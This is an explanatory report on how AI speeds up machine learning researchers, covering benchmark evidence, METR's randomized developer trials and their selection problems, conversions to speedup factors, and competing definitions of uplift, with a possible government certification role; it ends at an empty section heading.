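# Government-run trials of how much AI speeds up machine learning researchers

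## What is an uplift trial, and why would a government run one on AI researchers?

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much faster or better people work with artificial intelligence (AI) than without it, or with a newer AI than with an older one. Researchers have run such trials in software development, customer service, legal work and laboratory biology. This report covers trials on machine learning researchers at frontier companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models. These researchers use AI to build the next AI, so how much it speeds them up affects how fast AI will improve. A government may want an estimate of that speedup that doesn't come from the companies.

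### AI that helps to build AI

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of the work of developing AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research and development (R&D) work into four stages: thinking of ideas and deciding which to pursue, designing experiments, running them (sometimes across many machines at once), and analysing the results. Writing and debugging code is mostly part of designing experiments. AI can do a small part of this work, such as suggesting hypotheses, or in principle all of it.

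The worry is that AI could improve the software that produces the next AI, which would do the same in turn, so that progress sped up while everything around it stayed as slow as before. Working out what a new technology does and how to respond already takes years, as Chan and colleagues point out, and displaced workers would not retrain faster because laboratories moved faster. In August 2026, the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) gave the example of hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model brought a marked jump in hacking ability, and in the most worrying scenarios jumps of that size would come every week or every day. The US government has a programme of 30 days' early access to new models, which lets defenders find and patch weaknesses before attackers have the same tools, but this would be of little use if four more models arrived in those 30 days. IFP also warns that people would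 oversee less of the work as AI did more of it.

There are two reasons to doubt that the loop would keep accelerating. Experiments need computing power, which does not grow just because ideas come faster. Returns to research effort may also diminish, in which case even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend. IFP takes both possibilities seriously. Planning therefore requires an estimate of how large the speedup is, not just evidence that AI helps.

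### Why test scores do not settle it

Most of what outsiders know about AI's research ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and from AI companies' own experiments. IFP reviewed this evidence and found support for the claim that automation is advancing. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, has doubled roughly every seven months. Under a fixed time budget, Anthropic's models beat humans at making AI training run faster. On an open problem in AI safety, they achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar five to seven days achieved 23%. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, made a simple forecast that AI will perform over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

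IFP was less sure whether any of this had already sped up AI progress. Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

Even perfect benchmark scores wouldn't show how much AI speeds up a human researcher. Benchmark tasks lack the ambiguous goals, long delays and coordination with colleagues that research involves. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks also mostly test AI working alone, whereas a person working with AI has to instruct it, wait for it and check its output. This can take more time than the AI saves. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers took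 about a fifth longer with AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) note in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

Then there is the rest of the job. In a July note on researcher uplift, METR (2026) splits a researcher's time into coding and everything else, since a gain in the first need not carry over in full to the whole. Suppose coding takes half the week and AI makes it ten times as fast. The same week's work now takes 55% of the old time, which makes the researcher about 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the figure would still only reach 2. (This assumes that the researcher goes on doing the same mix of work, which is doubtful.)

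The tests also stop being useful once a model solves nearly every task, because the next model has little room to score higher. Chan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached this point on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by early 2026. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure as they grew.

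### The terms of a trial

Uplift is the change that access to AI causes in what people achieve or how fast they achieve it. If a programmer fixes a bug in two hours with AI and would have needed three without it, the uplift is the hour saved. No one can observe uplift directly in a single case, because nobody can fix the same bug for the first time twice. The methods below therefore estimate it across many cases. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer because some studies find that AI does not help.

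In a randomized trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI. A programmer with 200 bugs to fix might toss a coin for each and use AI only on heads. The toss doesn't depend on how hard a bug is, so both groups get roughly the same number of hard bugs, and a large difference in average time must come from the AI. The bugs that came up tails are the control group, which goes without the AI being tested. Researchers can also give the control group last year's AI. The trial then measures uplift over last year's AI, which is usually smaller than uplift over no AI.

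In an observational study, researchers examine work as it happened, without assigning anyone to use or avoid AI. A firm might use its records to compare programmers who took up AI with those who did not. This is cheap and realistic, but the programmers who took up AI may already have been faster.

That is an example of a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. Selection effects can occur in randomized trials too. If the programmers who rely on AI most refuse to join because they might be assigned to work without it, the trial measures the people whom AI helps least. Becker and colleagues concluded that such refusals had probably lowered the estimate of speedup in METR's second developer trial.

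A confidence interval is the range a study reports around its estimate to account for chance. With the usual 95% interval, about 95 in 100 such studies would produce a range that contains the true value. A trial might find that AI cuts bug-fixing time by 20%, with an interval from 5% to 35%. If the interval instead ran from a 50% cut to a 10% increase, the trial would not show whether AI helped at all.

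### Turning percentages into a speedup factor

Studies tend to report a percentage change in time, which is harder to compare than a speedup factor. The speedup factor is the average time without AI divided by the average time with AI. A factor of 2 means the work is twice as fast with AI, and a factor below 1 means it is slower. If AI changes the time by a fraction *c* (positive for more time, negative for less), the factor is 1 / (1 + *c*).

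| Reported change in time with AI | Calculation | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| 19% more | 1 / 1.19 | about 0.84 |
| no change | 1 / 1.00 | 1 |
| 18% less | 1 / 0.82 | about 1.22 |
| 50% less | 1 / 0.50 | 2 |
| 80% less | 1 / 0.20 | 5 |
| 90% less | 1 / 0.10 | 10 |

The conversion is useful because a small change in the percentage of time saved can mean a large change in speed. In the last two rows, going from 80% less time to 90% less doubles the factor. The ends of a confidence interval convert in the same way, so the interval from 5% to 35% less time becomes a range from about 1.05 to 1.54.

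### Who would run it, and what a certificate would state

Two government AI institutes are the obvious candidates to run such a trial. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI models for weaknesses before they come into wide use, often together with their developers. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan says AISI's purpose is to build the scientific capability inside government to understand these systems as they evolve.

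Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sits in the Department of Commerce. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year and make it the government's central hub for AI expertise, with staff posted inside the companies.

Certification here means a formal finding by an authorised body that a threshold has or has not been crossed. The threshold could be a speedup factor, so an institute might certify that a company's current AI makes its researchers less than three times as fast as they would be without it. Some companies have written their own thresholds, but IFP found that government and industry had not agreed on any guidelines for a surge in capability driven by automated research, so for now a certifying body would first have to choose a threshold. IFP wants CAISI to draft guidelines. Crossing a threshold would then prompt the government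 and the companies to consider moving people and computing power out of automated research and into safety work or wider use of existing AI.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures at first and more than 1,300 by August 4 (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI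 and Anthropic endorsed the request.

The letter is weak evidence about the speed of research. Its full text, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says it is hard to predict how much automation will accelerate progress and gives no estimate. The signatories were also self-selected and few. By one early count, they made up about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff.

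IFP's August report was in part a reply to the letter. IFP judged the risks serious enough to justify preparation, but called policymakers "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast the pace of these changes". It considered open letters and companies' private studies insufficient evidence. The following month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also started from the premise that the world cannot currently see what goes on in those labs. In response, the company published figures of its own and planned to bring outside evaluators onto its premises. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes work inside the company, and warns that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than counts of code and experiments.

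A weakness of company figures is that the company picks them. Chan and colleagues expect firms to share strong benchmark results for marketing and recruitment, and think they may leave out weak ones. Their 14 proposed measures include randomized trials that compare people with AI, people without it and AI alone on AI research tasks. They rate these trials as only moderately feasible, mainly because skilled participants are expensive. They suggest the trials to companies, and ask governments to set up confidential reporting of other information, such as how firms divide their computing power. IFP's list of what companies should disclose includes no randomized trials. A government-run trial on a company's own researchers would go further than either proposal.

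### Has any government run one?

Web and news searches up to December 6, 2026 turned up no government-run uplift trial on the researchers of a frontier company.

Governments have run or paid for uplift studies of people other than AI researchers. AISI commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomized trial in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI and the UK government's Future of Work Unit also piloted a study of common workplace tasks, *AI and the future of work*, aimed at a representative sample of the British workforce. In the United States, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) reported on a study at Los Alamos, a government laboratory.

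The学closest study in subject matter was run by a nonprofit, METR. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speedup factor of 1.8. This result measures uplift over an older AI on a single task, so it doesn't show the gain over working without AI or the gain across a researcher's whole job.

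METR has also studied AI's effect on research inside a frontier company, though without running a trial. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. This estimate measures how quickly the models improve, which could differ a lot from how much faster the researchers work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

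A confidential government trial could exist with no public record. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people running them, and three of those studies were never expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

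## Did AI slow experienced developers down?

Before METR turned to AI researchers, it ran two randomized trials on software developers. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had saved them time. A repeat that began in August 2025 suggested a speedup, but so many developers avoided working without AI that METR did not trust the estimate. A trial on researchers at frontier AI companies could fail for the same reason.

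### How the early-2025 trial worked

Earlier experiments mostly gave people small artificial exercises, such as writing a basic web server, or counted lines of code and submitted changes. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, since AI may write wordier code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had developers bring their own real work, and fixed the list of tasks before randomly choosing the ones on which developers could use AI.

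The 16 developers were regular contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They typically had more than ten years of experience, including an average of five on the project they worked on in the trial. The projects were old and large, averaging about 1.1 million lines of code. Some were machine learning libraries, such as scikit-learn and Hugging Face's Transformers, and at least 40 of the trial's 246 tasks came from these. But these tasks were ordinary software maintenance, such as fixing bugs and adding features, not research experiments.

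Each developer first listed tasks, usually of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. If so, they could use any AI tool or none; otherwise, they could use ordinary search engines but not generative AI. Developers did the tasks in any order and recorded their screens. They then sent each change to a colleague for review and logged the hours they had worked until it was ready to go into the project. METR paid them $150 an hour.

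When developers used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can edit files and run commands. They usually used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were close to the best models available at the time. METR supplied the subscriptions and gave each developer basic training in a 30-minute call. Before the trial, 93% of the developers had used AI tools like ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor.

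### The result

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated that AI increased the time per task by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This is a speedup factor of 0.84, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.98.

The raw averages looked worse for AI, with a gap of 34%. But the coin toss had happened to give AI slightly harder tasks. Developers had forecast that the average AI task would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the average no-AI task. METR corrected for this with an equation:

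log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast) + noise

Here "AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and "forecast" is the developer's own estimate of the time needed without AI. The number *b* measures how much AI changes the time taken on tasks with the same forecast. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change in time is e^*b* − 1, so a *b* of about 0.17 means 19% more time. Developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the result could not influence the forecasts.

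METR still found a slowdown in most of its checks. Several other versions of the equation gave similar estimates. Developers had reported their own hours, but screen recordings of the same tasks gave nearly the same slowdown (25%, compared with 24% from the developers' reports). When the trial ended, 27 tasks were still waiting for review, so METR had to estimate how long corrections would take. Adding an hour to each of these tasks in only one group, either AI-allowed or no-AI, still gave a slowdown of between 14% and 23%. METR also found little cheating, with developers using AI on 3 of the 54 no-AI tasks whose recordings it checked.

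### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the tasks, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to spend 76 minutes with AI and later thought they had spent 80, but the measured average was 119. Outside experts were further off when METR described the trial to them, with 34 economists predicting savings of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

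Tasks that the developers expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times (1 would be a perfect match). METR found no slowdown on the tasks where they had predicted AI would save the most time, a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the predicted savings shrank. So the developers could roughly rank their tasks by how well AI suited them, but they were wrong about whether it helped overall.

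One possible reason is that the work felt easier. Some developers told METR that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, which suggests that they found it useful in some way. Others noticed no difference in effort, and METR left this explanation open.

People can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an older experiment on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which freelancers finished a standard exercise 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Subtracting a fixed amount of optimism therefore won't correct self-reports. The error depends on the work and the tool, and researchers can't determine its size from a survey alone.

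### Where the time went

METR paid people to label what developers were doing in the screen recordings, to within about ten seconds, which yielded 84 usable hours of video. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were idle somewhat more often. On tasks where they could use AI, reviewing and cleaning up its output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

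METR then looked into 21 possible causes of the slowdown. It found evidence for five and evidence against six, and could not settle the other ten, including the delay from waiting.

Over-optimism was one of the five factors with support. It explains how AI could slow developers down even though they were free to ignore it. Someone who wrongly believes that a tool is helping will keep using it.

The developers also knew their projects extremely well. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they rated themselves expert or needed little documentation. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares a change) thought AI had saved three hours. Another said of specialised code he maintained himself, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

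A related cause was that the model lacked knowledge nobody had written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. People who knew the data understood this, but the model had never seen the data, and explaining it all in a prompt was hard.

The size of the projects also seemed to matter. Developers complained that the AI made stray edits elsewhere in large files, which they had to find and undo. The last of the five causes was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and doing it by hand.

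These explanations are less certain than the 19% slowdown. They rest largely on interviews and on comparisons between small groups of tasks, and METR warned that the trial was too small to test such comparisons properly.

### Objections to the early-2025 trial

The study had only sixteen developers, and the interval nearly reaches zero. METR's main analysis treats tasks as the experimental units because METR randomized tasks rather than developers. When METR also accounted for chance in which developers joined, the interval became somewhat wider.

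*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as the effects of medical and economic treatments vary between trials. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial could find that developers using AI take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The range is this wide mostly because of the borrowed assumption, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. Still, the paper makes a fair general point that the trial is decent evidence about similar developers working on similar projects, but weak evidence about anyone else.

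METR found little sign that the developers were slower because they hadn't learned to use Cursor. Those who had used it before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks from each developer barely changed the estimate, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor.

Beyond 50 hours METR had data from just one developer, who was about 25% faster with AI. This looked like a hint that long practice pays off. After publication, however, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had in fact used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed that developer down, and with both of them included the speedup fell to roughly zero. Two people can't settle the matter, and METR accepts that much more practice might help. (It also notes a complication: people who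 lean on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look better in a trial.)

METR largely agrees with the third objection, that the projects were unusual. It says its results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and do not show that AI fails to help most developers. Even in this trial, a quarter of the developers were not slower with AI. The tasks also excluded work such as reviewing other people's code, and were fairly short because METR had asked developers to split up anything longer than two hours. It is unclear how well the results apply to AI researchers. They too are experts who often work in code they know, but a new experiment may start from fresh code, where AI could help more.

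A participant raised a different problem in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. This developer had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to describe neatly, although AI might have sped it up more. METR had also considered that heavy AI users might refuse to join at all. Nobody mentioned this during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that they were unlikely to take part again because they did not want to give up AI on half of their work.

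### The repeat

METR began repeating the trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. According to METR (2026), the repeat covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Ten of the developers had been in the earlier trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Developers again submitted tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, but the pay was now $50 an hour.

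| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| Repeat, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Both estimates from the repeat are consistent with AI making no difference. Still, the change from 19% more time to 18% less is large, and the two intervals overlap only between 2% and 9% more time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all of it. Better tools and more practice are obvious possible explanations. But only ten of the original sixteen developers came back, and they were the ones still willing to do half their tasks without AI, which may also have affected the result.

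METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It based this view mainly on conversations with participants and called its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Why METR did not trust the estimate

The first problem was recruitment. Throughout 2025, more open-source developers had begun using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a coding task largely by themselves. More of the developers METR approached now said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost the people with the highest expectations of it. The lower pay probably drove some developers away too. METR believed that high expectations of AI were the main reason developers declined, but it had changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so the trial itself can't show how much each contributed.

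Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they were leaving out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

The coin toss doesn't prevent this, because it happens after a developer has submitted a task. To see how much can be missed, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes without AI. AI saves a little time on seven of them and does nearly all the work on the other three.

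| Tasks | Total without AI | Total with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary tasks | 420 min | 378 min | 10% less |
| Three tasks that suit AI | 180 min | 36 min | 80% less |
| All ten | 600 min | 414 min | 31% less |

If the developer submits all ten tasks, the trial should measure a saving of about 31%, a speedup factor of 1.45. If the developer withholds the three that suit AI, it should measure 10%, a factor of 1.11. The randomization is still sound, and 10% is the correct answer for the seven ordinary tasks. Recruiting a thousand more developers who behaved the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 10%.

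For this distortion to occur, developers need only a rough idea of which tasks suit AI. Even in early 2025, when they were very wrong about AI's overall effect, they ranked their tasks fairly well by how much it would help.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. One finished none of their no-AI tasks. This is worse in a way, since it upsets the balance that the toss had created. Suppose that four no-AI tasks would take 30, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, an average of 60, while four similar AI tasks average 45, so AI cuts the average time by 25%. If the developer abandons the 120-minute task, the no-AI average drops to 40 minutes, and AI appears to increase the average time by 12.5%. METR's adjustment for forecast length would correct some of this, but only if the developer had forecast that the task would be long. The problem was much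 smaller in the early-2025 trial, where developers failed to finish about as many AI tasks (six) as no-AI tasks (seven).

METR also considered the time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. A developer who sets an agent to work on one task often turns to something else until it finishes. If two agents each complete a task in the same hour, and the developer logs an hour for each, the developer has recorded two hours of work in one hour.

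Even correct times would not have measured all of AI's effects. Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Others had started taking on different kinds of tasks that agents made practical, so time saved per task no longer matched the value gained.

METR concluded that its figures were probably a lower bound on the effect of AI on these developers. This is uncertain because refusals and withheld tasks push the estimate down, but differences in quality may not. METR also noted that the selection effects seemed to involve only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the figures could be.

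### How much could selection have hidden?

The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to see how much the effect varied. Taking all the developers together, TFD found that AI reduced time by 6%.

TFD then split the tasks by the time savings developers had forecast before the coin toss. AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This is consistent with developers being able to tell which tasks suit AI, although TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting because it produced a larger gap. The effect also varied between developers, with an estimated 25% reduction for the one AI helped most.

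TFD used these figures to make a rough estimate of the effect across all tasks and developers, including those missing from the data. It assumed that half of each were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases observed. For tasks, this means averaging the observed 6% with 13%, which is seven points higher (the gap between 12% and 5%), to get about 9.5%. The same step for the most-helped developer gives about 28.5%. The average of those two results is close to TFD's estimate of 20% less time, or a speedup factor of 1.25.

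TFD deliberately leaned towards high values and did not offer 20% as a best guess. Its assumption that half of the tasks are missing is generous, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, and they may have withheld only a few each. But the method could also be too cautious, because it fills the gaps with tasks like those in the data. The task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without is a saving of 90%, far larger than any TFD found there. Reanalysis cannot recover the times of tasks that developers never submitted.

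### Why these figures do not describe 2026 tools

There is fairly good evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down experienced developers, on average, when they worked on mature projects they knew well. In late 2025, AI probably sped up many open-source developers, but nobody has properly measured by how much.

Both trials are too old to replace a measurement made now. Developers did most of the early-2025 tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus. The participant who wrote about withholding tasks thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later. The repeat used late-2025 tools, and models have improved a good deal since. The 1.8-fold speedup in METR's November 2026 pilot was a gain over Opus 4.6, which is much newer than any model in the early-2025 trial.

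It would also be a mistake to extrapolate from 19% slower and 18% faster to the present. The two trials differed in who took part, what participants were paid and which tasks they held back, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure a rate of progress.

### What METR proposed to do instead

In the same February 2026 post, METR listed six other ways to study the question. Two are variations on the basic experiment. METR could run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps for higher pay, so that fewer people refuse or drop out. It could also randomize by developer instead of by task, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, because those who dislike giving up AI for half of their work would dislike giving it up entirely even more. The estimate would also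 be less precise. With 57 developers, there would be 57 random assignments instead of more than 800, and differences in skill between the two groups could easily obscure the effect of AI.

A third option is to give everyone the same task. Participants cannot withhold tasks because they do not choose them, and the results are easy to compare. But this design loses the main strength of the early-2025 trial, in which developers did real work in code they had known for years.

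METR's other three options don't use random assignment. One is to test AI agents working alone, as benchmarks do. Another is to survey people with carefully chosen questions, perhaps along with a record of how they spend their time. METR remained optimistic about surveys despite its own findings on self-reports, and later surveyed 349 technical workers.

The last approach is to study records of ordinary work. By early 2026, Claude Code wrote about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That shows how widely people use the tool, but not how much time it saves them. Transcripts of people's sessions with an agent offer more detail. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used them to estimate savings for seven of METR's own technical staff over one month. It covered only Claude Code, so it missed their work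 with other AI tools. It estimated working time from the messages people typed, which is difficult when a user has Claude Code start further sessions, because messages written by the model can look like a person's. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes. Such records also have no control group, so researchers have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

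METR's newest trial, the November 2026 pilot, uses the fixed-task design. The control group used an older model instead of no AI, which is much easier for participants who have come to depend on AI. The pilot counted only active human work, so it excluded the time an agent spent running by itself. METR released the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

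## What exactly should be measured?

"AI makes this researcher twice as fast" could mean that tasks from a few years ago would now take half as long. It could also mean that today's tasks would take twice as long without AI, or that the researcher's output is worth twice as much. These figures can differ widely for the same person in the same week. None of them measures how fast the researcher's team works or how fast AI improves.

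### Three measures for one person

For some developers in METR's repeat trial, time saved per task no longer matched the value gained. METR set out a way to handle this in a note of May 2026. It separates old tasks, which a person would do on a typical day if AI were not available, from new tasks, which the same person does on a typical day knowing that it is. This gives three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
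- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Value uplift is the worth of a day's output with AI, divided by the worth of a day's output without it, when the person chooses the tasks freely in both cases.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, they now finish four documents and eight pull requests a day.

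The old tasks took eight hours and would take six with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. Value uplift depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents. METR supposes that the value of a day is √(documents × pull requests), which makes each kind of work more useful when there is more of the other. Documents stay at four while pull requests rise from four to eight, so value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or +41%.

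In a more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Under the same formula, the engineer does best by splitting the day equally between the two kinds of work. The engineer then produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, or four documents and four pull requests with it.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
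|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 h / 6 h = +33% | 8 h / 4.8 h = +67% |
| Value uplift | 5.66 / 4 = +41% | 4 / 1.79 = +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 h / 8 h = +50% | 24 h / 8 h = +200% |

The engineer in the right-hand column could truthfully claim to be either 1.7 or 3 times as fast. Because of such gaps, METR's (2026) survey of technical workers had separate questions about value and speed.

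### Why value falls in the middle

Under some assumptions the three measures always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

The milder example shows why. With AI, the old tasks would take only six of the eight hours. The engineer could spend the other two on more of the same mix, completing 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests in total, worth a third more than before. The engineer preferred four documents and eight pull requests, so that combination must be worth at least as much, and value uplift must be at least 33%.

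The same reasoning, applied to the day without AI, gives the upper limit. On that day, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix, which would have been worth two-thirds as much as the new day's output. The engineer preferred to do four of each, so the old day's output was worth at least two-thirds as much as the new day's. The value of a day's output can therefore have risen by at most half.

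*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the general case and traces it to A. A. Konüs's work on the cost of living. When rents fall, the saving on a household's old purchases understates its gain, because the household can also change what it buys. The saving on its new purchases overstates the gain, because the household would not have bought all of them at the old prices.

The proof assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value, and that they know how much AI helps with each task. It also assumes that doing half as much of everything is worth half as much. This last assumption is doubtful for research, where half an experiment may be worth nothing.

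### Tasks that people do only because they are cheap

Uplift on new tasks overstates value most when AI makes it quick to do something nobody would have done by hand. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building apps for his own use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt, doing in minutes work that would have taken months. But he had built almost none before, even after earlier AI tools had made it easier, which suggests that the apps were never worth much to him.

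Research staff also use AI for tasks they would not have done by hand. In METR's July note on researcher uplift, Thomas Kwa lists examples from his workplace, including building a tool that draws all the dependencies in a project and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He argues that such work still has some value. Suppose a task takes 25 hours by hand and one hour with AI. Someone who does it with AI but would never have done it by hand presumably thinks it is worth at least one hour of their other work but less than 25, whereas uplift on new tasks counts it as the full 25.

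A trial in which people bring their current work, as METR's developers did, measures something close to uplift on new tasks, meaning those people take on now that they have AI. It misses any tasks they withhold. In early 2025 this uplift was probably close to uplift on the tasks developers would have taken on without AI, since agents had not yet changed what they worked on. The difference is likely to be much larger for researchers who have used strong agents for a year.

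Mixing the two kinds of task causes a different error. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Anthropic's Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of the tasks on a standard occupational list, weighted by wages. They then applied an 80% time saving to those tasks, based on Claude conversations. But people bring Claude the parts of a job that it does well. A translator who finishes one paragraph five times as fast with Claude may not translate five times as fast overall.

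### When the order breaks down

People divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and METR's early-2025 developers were badly wrong about how much it helped them. Suppose that AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the reverse and switches to two documents and seven pull requests a day. Uplift on old tasks is still 33%. Uplift on new tasks is only 12.5%, because they take eight hours with AI and would have taken nine without it. Both measures show a gain, but by METR's formula the value of the day has fallen from 4 without AI to 3.74 with it, a drop of about 6%.

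METR gives other reasons why the order can fail. People may use AI today even though it makes them less productive, because they are learning to use it. Employers find it hard to reward people for exactly what is valuable, and there is no standard way to divide a day into tasks.

Even for a fixed list of tasks, the measured speedup depends on the method of averaging. If AI cuts a ten-minute task to one minute and leaves a 100-minute task unchanged, the average of the two speedups is 5.5, but total time falls only from 110 minutes to 101, a speedup of 1.09.

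### From one person to a team

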